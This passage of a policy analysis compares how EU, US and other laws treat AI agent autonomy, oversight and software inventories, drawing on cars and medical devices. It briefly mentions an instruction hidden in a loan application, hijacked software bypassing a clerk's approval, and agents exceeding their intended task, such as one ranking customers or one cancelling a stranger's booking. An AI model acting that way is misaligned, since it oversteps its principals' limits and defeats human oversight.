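The act exempts some systems within the listed uses. A provider can claim the exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and has to document it. Human involvement can help show that the system does no more than one of these things, but adding an approval step isn't enough to qualify.

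For example, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants can't be, even if a teacher makes the final choice, because the ranking is likely to influence that choice. Firm A's credit tool would also be ineligible because it evaluates people's economic situation, which is profiling, and a system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

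These rules prevent a company from avoiding the act by hiring someone just to click "approve". They are less fair to a company with a careful clerk, because it gets no lighter classification. But a provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it can't know how careful each customer's clerk will be.

The Commission applies the same reasoning to agents that work together towards a listed use. Its guidelines treat them as one high-risk system, even if some of them would be exempt alone. This assesses combined risks better than reading separate inventories does. But it wouldn't cover firm B's two agents that can together divert payments, because they don't serve a listed use either separately or together.

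### Adding new high-risk uses

When the Commission considers extending the list, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override decisions that may cause harm. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add a use without new legislation.

Under this power, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. Ordinary supplier payments would fail the first test and probably the second. The Commission also couldn't add "any agent that acts without approval", because that describes a way of working found in every area of business. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the act to do that. They amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but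 left these criteria unchanged.

### Autonomy as a property of the model

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the invoice agent. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

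Annex XIII uses "autonomy" in a different sense from the one that applies to firms A and B. The term appears in a criterion about tests of a model's capabilities, alongside the number of tasks the model can do and the tools it can access. The criterion concerns how much a model could do unaided, which is the same at both firms if they use the same model. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider and wouldn't determine how much firm B's agent may pay unattended.

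### What human oversight requires

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Deployers must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

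Article 14 doesn't generally require a human in the loop. The provider of firm A's credit tool might comply by having a clerk approve each refusal, or by having one monitor decisions and reverse them where necessary. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. Even for high-risk uses, EU law seldom sets a maximum level of autonomy. The provider must instead match the oversight to the system. This suits a law that covers uses from exam marking to border control, but it makes it harder to say in advance what counts as a breach.

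### Where the two laws meet

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be secure against attackers. If a system is a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that act's essential cybersecurity requirements, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The manufacturer shows this in its EU declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a product complies with the law. The July 2026 amendments repeated this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act in the AI Act to make it more visible.

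The shortcut saves the manufacturer from proving the same thing twice, but it covers only cybersecurity. The manufacturer must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, and all of Article 14. A credit tool could have a complete SBOM and strong defences against intruders while giving the clerk no practical way to reverse a refusal.

Security assessors have to look beyond components. For a high-risk AI product, the manufacturer's cybersecurity risk assessment should consider risks to fundamental rights, where relevant, and attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves, including by poisoning its training data. An instruction to the model hidden in a loan application would therefore be a cybersecurity concern, while the AI Act's other requirements would cover a tool that wrongly refused honest applicants because of a badly chosen threshold.

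### The SBOM and the technical file

Providers of high-risk systems must also prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV of the AI Act. It covers software versions, how the components fit together, any pre-trained systems from other suppliers, the origin of the training data, and cybersecurity measures. The G7 agencies' clusters for an SBOM for AI cover much of the same information.

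Annex IV goes further on autonomy by also requiring an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. This assessment is the closest thing in EU law to an inventory entry for autonomy, and it is part of a safety law. Deployers also get some of this information, because the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, but they have no similar right to the SBOM.

For a product covered by both acts, the Cyber Resilience Act calls for a single set of technical documentation. The SBOM and the description of human oversight could therefore be in the same file, even though they come from different laws. A security team still couldn't search the file the way it searches an SBOM, because only the SBOM has to be machine-readable and the oversight assessment may be several pages of prose. The file also might not show the deployer's current settings. For the ordinary invoice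 agent, nobody has to write the oversight assessment.

The AI Act has its own inventory, an EU database in which providers register most systems intended for the listed uses. Providers must describe a system's purpose and, briefly, how it works, but the database has no field for level of autonomy. They must also register systems that use the exemption, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information required.

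### Separate standards

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight and cybersecurity as separate areas in the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.

The standards bodies have kept cybersecurity separate from autonomy. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Luxembourg's government, lists draft prEN 18229-3 on human oversight in the same series as drafts on logging and transparency. Cybersecurity has its own draft, prEN 18282, which CEN submitted for public comment on 7 May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282*.

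The division makes sense for the people writing the standards, since knowing how to prevent the poisoning of training data is little help in designing a screen that a tired clerk will read properly. It causes difficulty when an attacker can bypass an approval step. An oversight specialist might check that the clerk can reject a credit decision, while a security specialist checks the software for flaws, but someone also has to check whether hijacked software could skip the clerk. A separate draft standard on risk management could assign that check, and the provider's own risk assessment should cover it regardless.

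CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

### When the duties start

This delay was one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. The main dates as they now stand are listed below. The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation itself were set when those laws were adopted.

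| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for the listed high-risk uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including the SBOM duty |
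| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

The SBOM duty and the oversight duty for the listed uses therefore start nine days apart, and neither applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new high-risk dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to plan for another delay.

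Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption matters for autonomy because a deployer can give an agent much more freedom without changing its design. If the provider had offered an unattended mode from the start, a customer who switched it on in 2029 probably wouldn't bring the system under the rules.

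### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation covers tampering and autonomy in the same annex. Manufacturers must protect machines against corruption, which includes tampering with their software, and make their control systems safe and reliable.

Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet extra conditions. An example might be a warehouse robot that adjusts its routes as it learns. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded, and let people correct the machine at any time. These limits are firmer than those in Article 14. A manufacturer can mark a robot's movement space on a floor plan, but it's harder to set an equivalent boundary for an agent that can write and run its own code.

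The regulation requires an outside assessment of machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. Working unattended doesn't trigger that assessment by itself, because a system can be autonomous without being self-evolving, like a robot that follows a fixed program alone all night. A self-evolving system can also have little autonomy, for example if a robot learns from its sensors but waits for a worker to approve each movement.

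It does trigger other rules. Where relevant, mobile machines with an autonomous mode, such as driverless forklifts, need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely, stop or start it, and move it to a safe position. A rule can specify these actions because stopping a forklift usually makes it safer, whereas stopping the invoice agent may come too late.

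Until July 2026, the AI Act's full high-risk regime was also due to apply to AI that performs safety functions in machines. The amendments removed most of this overlap with the Machinery Regulation and instructed the Commission to write corresponding requirements, including human oversight, into that regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The Cyber Resilience Act still applies to connected machines, and complying with it can help a manufacturer show that it has met the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption and on control systems. The manufacturer has to demonstrate how the two laws' requirements overlap, because complying with one doesn't automatically satisfy the other.

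### Does the AI Act already cover agents?

In its answer on agents, the European Commission acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't define them or treat them as a separate category, but considers the act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them. The law firm ECIJA took this as confirmation that the act fully covers agents in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

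Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was a little more cautious in April. She also said the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. Her initial views, given in reply to the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky, raised questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

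The doubt is understandable. The Commission says only that an agent will "typically" be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. But the act's definition of an AI system depends on whether the system infers how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and doesn't mention an interface. An agent that moves money between bank accounts does that, even if it runs in the background and no user ever talks to it. The Commission is probably right about nearly all current agents.

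The act can cover a firm and still impose few duties on it. Firm B would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the 2026 amendments softened. The act's prohibitions, such as the one on harmful manipulation, would apply to its agent but have little bearing on invoices. If the agent emailed suppliers about missing order numbers, its provider would have to make sure the suppliers knew they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. An agent that communicates only with other machines doesn't need to give that notice, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. None of these duties concerns payments made without approval.

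The better argument for a gap is that a provider must state a system's intended purpose before selling it, whereas an agent may choose its own steps later. For example, a company might tell a general office agent to reduce late payments, and the agent might start ranking customers by their personal finances, a listed high-risk use that nobody requested.

Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. This would make it hard to sell an agent for almost any task without taking on the high-risk duties. It could also go too far, since many general office agents could rank job applicants,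 which is a high-risk use. Providers might respond by describing their agents more narrowly, which helps only if the agents stay within the description.

Defenders of the current approach can reply that the list is deliberately short. The Commission says that it avoids unnecessary burdens on most AI systems, and firm B shows why that might be sensible. The firm risks its own money, chose its own limit and can lower it at any time. A law requiring it to document human oversight of a 200-euro stationery bill would cost more than it saved.

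That defence is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. In the gym case, the person who lost a place in the queue hadn't chosen to use an agent and couldn't limit what it did. Booking an exercise class isn't a listed use, and the act doesn't impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The act therefore wouldn't have required Bird to make his agent ask before it cancelled a stranger's booking.

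The Commission calls its position on agents preliminary and says it may develop further strategies if necessary. Its AI Office has invited bids for technical work evaluating agents' safety and security together. The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that organisations assessing high-risk systems use to show which kinds they are competent to assess. The code helps providers of high-risk agents find a qualified assessor, but it doesn't make any agent high-risk.

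## What do cars and medical devices show about using both kinds of rule?

Regulators of cars and medical devices already apply both kinds of rule to the same product. In the United States, carmakers must be able to show who supplied certain software, and makers of connected medical devices must submit an SBOM. Separate safety rules govern whether a car may drive without a driver, or a device may diagnose without a doctor.

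### Who does the driving at each level

Most car regulators refer to the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard that engineers call J3016. Its six levels specify how a person and a system share the work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it. They also specify who takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits.

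| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or briefly intervenes | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
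| 4 | High automation | Drives in set conditions and, if necessary, brings the car to a safe stop | Need not supervise or take over |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Need not supervise or take over |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* says that people who are expected to pay attention are still driving, even if the car is steering and braking.

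The levels describe the roles that the manufacturer designed and explained to the user. If the user of a Level 3 system falls asleep, the system is still Level 3 and the user is still the person who should take over. SAE International describes these roles as technical, not legal, so the levels don't determine who pays for a crash.

A level also gives little information about where a car can drive itself. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and a robotaxi in city traffic is also at Level 4. SAE therefore defines the operating conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and area, separately as the operational design domain. Describing most features accurately requires both the level and the domain. The description also has to refer to a specific feature rather than the whole car, because the same car may offer Level 2 assistance on highways and Level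 4 parking.

### Why the levels make an awkward legal scale

Critics object that the public misreads the levels and that the levels weren't designed for regulation. The first objection is fair, since in 2021 SAE International revised the document that defines them partly to clear up frequent misunderstandings. SAE now stresses that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3, and it discourages the terms "self-driving" and "autonomous".

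Drivers do misjudge their own role. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as were 42 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users. But the questions were about products rather than levels, so the brand names and advertising may be largely to blame.

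The second complaint is only partly right. The standard imposes no requirements, and it warns against calling a feature unsafe because it does not meet the definition of a level. But one of its stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide which vehicles a law should cover.

The main difficulty for regulators is that the manufacturer assigns the level, based on what it intends the feature to do. According to SAE, no set of tests can conclusively verify that level. This matters when duties begin at a particular level. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, and in 2020 Tesla told the state that its automated steering feature for city streets was Level 2. The feature therefore needed no permit, and the driver remained responsible for watching the road.

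### Laws that use the levels and laws that avoid them

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, used the levels in a 2021 order that required companies to report certain crashes if the automation had been active in the 30 seconds beforehand. The severity threshold for reporting was lower at Levels 3 to 5 than at Level 2. A rough scale is tolerable here because misclassifying a car deprives the regulator of some data but doesn't put an unsafe car on the road.

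UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping. Its requirements concern what the system must do, although officials commonly describe it as a Level 3 rule. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It must prompt the driver to take over when necessary, and must bring the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. An amendment raised the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h.

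The regulation also requires protection against cyberattacks, and manufacturers show they meet this requirement by complying with Regulation 155, a separate UN rule on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act relies on the Cyber Resilience Act in a similar way.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the six levels with a single test of whether a vehicle can travel autonomously in a safe and legal way. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way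 the car drives itself.

The first part of this test would work well for the invoice agents, because firm A's clerk checks every payment, while nobody is ready to intervene when firm B's agent pays a 9,000-euro bill. The second part is harder to apply to AI agents. A careful bookkeeper might be a fair standard for an invoice agent, but no single human job is comparable to an agent that does whatever its user asks. The test is also largely untried, because in 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

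### California closes the freeways to Waymo

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. They began driving on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The company paused freeway service in May 2026, partly because some cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July.

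The fixes didn't fully work. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

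California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the restriction covers tests as well as passenger rides and lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars may still carry passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo voluntarily suspended its freeway rides in other states.

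The DMV changed where the cars could drive alone without changing their level or their components. An inventory entry reading "Level 4" would have been equally accurate on 10 and 12 November. A regulator could similarly bar an agent from paying any supplier whose bank details had changed in the past week, while still allowing its other payments.

The DMV also acted without waiting for a serious crash. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Potter notes that the company claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year as it put more cars on the road.

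Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counts 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, up to 19 November, including 536 that involved Waymo cars. Readers can infer little about safety from these counts without knowing how many miles each company drove.

A good average can hide a specific weakness, so Waymo's cars may crash less often than human drivers overall and still endanger road workers. But the bar on freeway driving could also do harm if passengers switch to cars with worse drivers. We can't tell from Waymo's overall figures whether it does, because they include other roads.

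The DMV could impose the restriction six days after the first November incident because Waymo already needed a DMV permit. Waymo also ran the whole fleet, so the department had to order only one company off the freeway. Firm B, however, needs no permit to let its agent pay invoices, and a regulator that discovered a shared fault might have to find thousands of separate deployers.

### From filing an SBOM to keeping records

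The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicles rule addresses a different danger, that China or Russia could use a car's software to collect data or take control of the car. The final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), prohibits the sale of new passenger cars containing certain software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. Restrictions on hardware take effect later.

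The rule covers software for wireless connections and for automated driving, generally SAE Levels 3 to 5. The bureau considered including driver assistance systems but narrowed the rule after public comments. It regards automated driving software as a valuable target partly because the software does so much of the driving. Autonomy therefore helps determine which components a company must investigate, even though this is a security rule about suppliers.

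In September 2024 the bureau proposed that companies file a bill of materials with an annual declaration. Companies objected that they didn't have enough time to gather the details and that the lists could expose confidential information. Under the final rule, a company instead certifies that its software contains nothing prohibited and that it has investigated its supply chain. It keeps the supporting records, which may include a software bill of materials, and supplies them if the bureau asks. A company that knowingly makes a false certification can face penalties.

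The bureau considered requiring records alone, but decided they would give companies too little reason to change their suppliers. Officials might discover a banned component only after the cars were on the road, and recalls seldom reach every car. Requiring a signed declaration before the first sale gives a company a reason to look for banned components earlier. Similarly, firm B would probably check an autonomy entry more carefully if its finance director had to certify it.

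One commenter suggested using US vehicle safety standards as a model. The bureau declined because those standards protect drivers and passengers, and weren't designed to deal with espionage or remote interference. But it borrowed some features, such as allowing a restricted component if the company can show it has reduced the risk.

The records the rule requires would be of limited use in an attack like the one on LiteLLM. The rule exempts most open-source software, and the minimum records don't include version numbers, so a carmaker that kept only those records might not know whether its cars contained a malicious release. These limits are reasonable for a rule about who supplied the software, but they mean that a legally required inventory may not help with patching.

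Carmakers have found even the supplier question hard to answer. Some suppliers won't share source code because they consider it their intellectual property, according to Jacobs in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus.

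In June 2026 the bureau added a list that has direct legal effect. Mondaq's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026) explains that carmakers may use an otherwise prohibited product if both the product and its supplier are on the list. If the bureau removes the supplier, the prohibition returns. On 4 December, Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026) reported a bipartisan agreement in Congress on legislation that would phase in wider bans from January 2027.

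The Commerce Department's rule and the DMV's restriction on Waymo could apply to the same car without overlapping, because the rule concerns who wrote the software and the restriction concerns whether the car recognises construction zones.

### One diagnostic device under both rules

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to medical devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that wants to sell one must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials (SBOM) covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The manufacturer must also submit a plan for handling newly discovered flaws and have a process for issuing patches. The FDA separately reviews whether the device is safe and effective for its intended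 use.

LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It makes the diagnosis without needing a doctor to interpret the images. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic takes the photographs and uploads them to a server. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

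The FDA authorised the device in April 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 per cent of the patients with more than mild retinopathy, missing about one in eight, and 89.5 per cent of those without it. The FDA judged this acceptable for use with a particular camera in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These limits serve much the same purpose as a car's operational design domain.

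That review took place before section 524B existed. If the manufacturer applied to sell a new version today, it would almost certainly have to include an SBOM, because the device works over the internet. The SBOM would help the manufacturer or a hospital find a flawed image-processing library, but it wouldn't show how many patients the software misses. The clinical study didn't test what would happen if an attacker changed "refer" to "screen again".

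That attack would be especially dangerous because no doctor looks at the image. A hospital's security team could learn this from the device's authorised use, which the FDA publishes, and give the device priority when a flaw appears in one of its components. The team wouldn't need an autonomy entry in the SBOM if it knew to check both documents.

This works because the manufacturer decides that the device will diagnose without a doctor, and the FDA reviews that decision before the device can be sold. A clinic can add a doctor's review or use the device outside its authorised purpose, but the published description is still a reliable starting point. The invoice agent has no equivalent document, because each customer decides how much it may pay without human approval.

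### What an agent lacks

A car has one task and the retinal software answers one question, so regulators can test each on its task and compare the results with human performance. A general agent might book flights and then reorganise a customer database, and good results on the first task are little evidence of how well it will do the second. Its provider also can't describe all its operating conditions in advance, because each new tool or website changes them.

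AI agents' failures are also harder to count than cars'. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months. Even with a complete list of errors, a regulator would need to know how much work the agents had done to calculate an error rate. Miles are a crude measure of driving, but the number of tasks is a much worse measure of an agent's work, because one task may be a two-line email and another a week of programming.

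A Level 4 car can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave both incomplete.

These differences are smaller for a narrow agent. The invoice agent has one task, its limits can be set in euros, and an auditor can count its wrong payments by comparing its payments with the purchase orders. A regulator could assess it in much the same way as the retinal software.

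For a general agent, the nearest equivalent to a freeway is an outside system it has to use, such as a bank's payment service or a hospital's prescribing software. The organisation running that system can define which actions agents may take there without approval, count their errors and shut out those that make too many. It can do this without knowing how the agents would behave elsewhere.

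## How are other governments regulating AI agents?

Few governments have the kind of power over AI agents that California has over robotaxis. Outside the European Union, the documents that deal most directly with autonomy, such as Singapore's and Australia's, are mostly voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. California and New York have binding laws, but these apply to companies that train the largest and most capable ("frontier") models, and their requirements depend little on how much freedom a customer later gives an agent. China is combining general guidelines with mandatory rules for particular sectors and devices.

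| Measure | Is autonomy named? | Is it binding? | Who is responsible? | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: White House accord | No | No | Six AI companies | Internal controls and outside audits |
| US: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only in describing catastrophic harm | Yes | Large model developers | Disclosure |
| US: SAFE AI Act (draft) | Through "meaningful human oversight" | Would be | Frontier developers | Disclosure, human control and limits on release |
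| US: Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Covers agents as a class | Voluntary for most | Organisations using agents | An inventory, monitoring and a way to cut off access |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework | Yes | No | Organisations deploying agents | Limits on action and human approval |
| Australia: agentic AI addendum | Yes | Best practice | Government agencies | Human control |
| China: May 2026 guidelines | Yes, in three tiers | Mostly not yet | Mainly providers | Human control and limits on action |
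| China: November 2026 device notice | Through permissions and tasks | Yes | Mainly device makers | Risk assessment and testing |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Through "meaningful human involvement" | Yes | Organisations making decisions about people | Disclosure and human review |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In the definition of AI | Yes | AI businesses | Human supervision of high-impact uses |

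### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company committed to internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

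Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists three steps the companies agreed to take by 31 December: form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

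The accord comes closest to addressing autonomy in its promise that models won't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The promise prohibits those outcomes whether or not a person is supervising. It doesn't cover an agent that does an intended task, such as paying an invoice, without supervision. The accord also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass their audits after quite different tests.

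### State laws that rely on size and harm

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding laws. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described their central requirement as a published safety protocol explaining how a major developer assesses and reduces risks and secures its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach.

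A developer's size determines whether it has these duties. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law defines the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under both state laws the harm must come from a single incident.

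Autonomy matters only within that definition of harm. One of the catastrophes SB 53 describes is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. Human involvement can affect whether an event counts as catastrophic, but not whether the developer has duties. Firm B doesn't train models, so it has no duties under the law. If its agent paid a fraudster 10,000 euros a day for a century, the total would also be only about 365 million euros, which is below the $1 billion threshold even if a court treated the payments as one incident.

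Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with the same threshold. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on that scale, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused that much harm.

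### Federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

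These bills regulate AI systems mainly by capability. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act based a company's duties on what its system can do and gave the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools. Firm B would be in that group whatever its payment limit.

The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to regulating autonomy directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The power covers how companies develop frontier models, so it wouldn't apply to an agent used for office work. The center would also have to define these levels, which is difficult because existing scales of autonomy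 conflict.

The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), one of its sponsors, adds that the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

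The Stop Rogue AI Act deals specifically with agents. It takes the inventory approach, but would list whole agents rather than software components. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports that the US standards institute NIST would have a year to write standards, which would include keeping a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, compares this to putting a driver's licence on every agent. That overstates what the bill would do, because a driver has to pass a test to get a licence. A number plate is a closer comparison, since it identifies a car without showing whether the driver is qualified.

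The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the Stop Rogue AI Act would push federal contractors to meet them. The federal government has recently used its buying power less to improve software security. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect a standard attestation of secure development practices from software suppliers. Agencies now decide what evidence to ask for, and may still request an attestation or an SBOM. If the bill passed, a contractor might have to list its AI agents for every agency, while each agency could ask for different evidence about the contractor's ordinary software.

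Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would regulate how agents act on large online platforms. Users could authorise agents to act there only in a "scope-limited, and revocable manner" (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). An agent would owe its user duties similar to those of a trustee, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The limit on scope would restrain agents at any level of autonomy, but the duty of loyalty to the user wouldn't protect other people. For example, the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was serving its user's interests, at least as it interpreted them.

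The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down, and would let the federal government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, justified it partly by pointing to AI that carries out financial transactions, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). A federal order against the underlying model would be a very blunt way to stop one bad payment at firm B, because it would also stop the agent at firm A, where a clerk checks everything.

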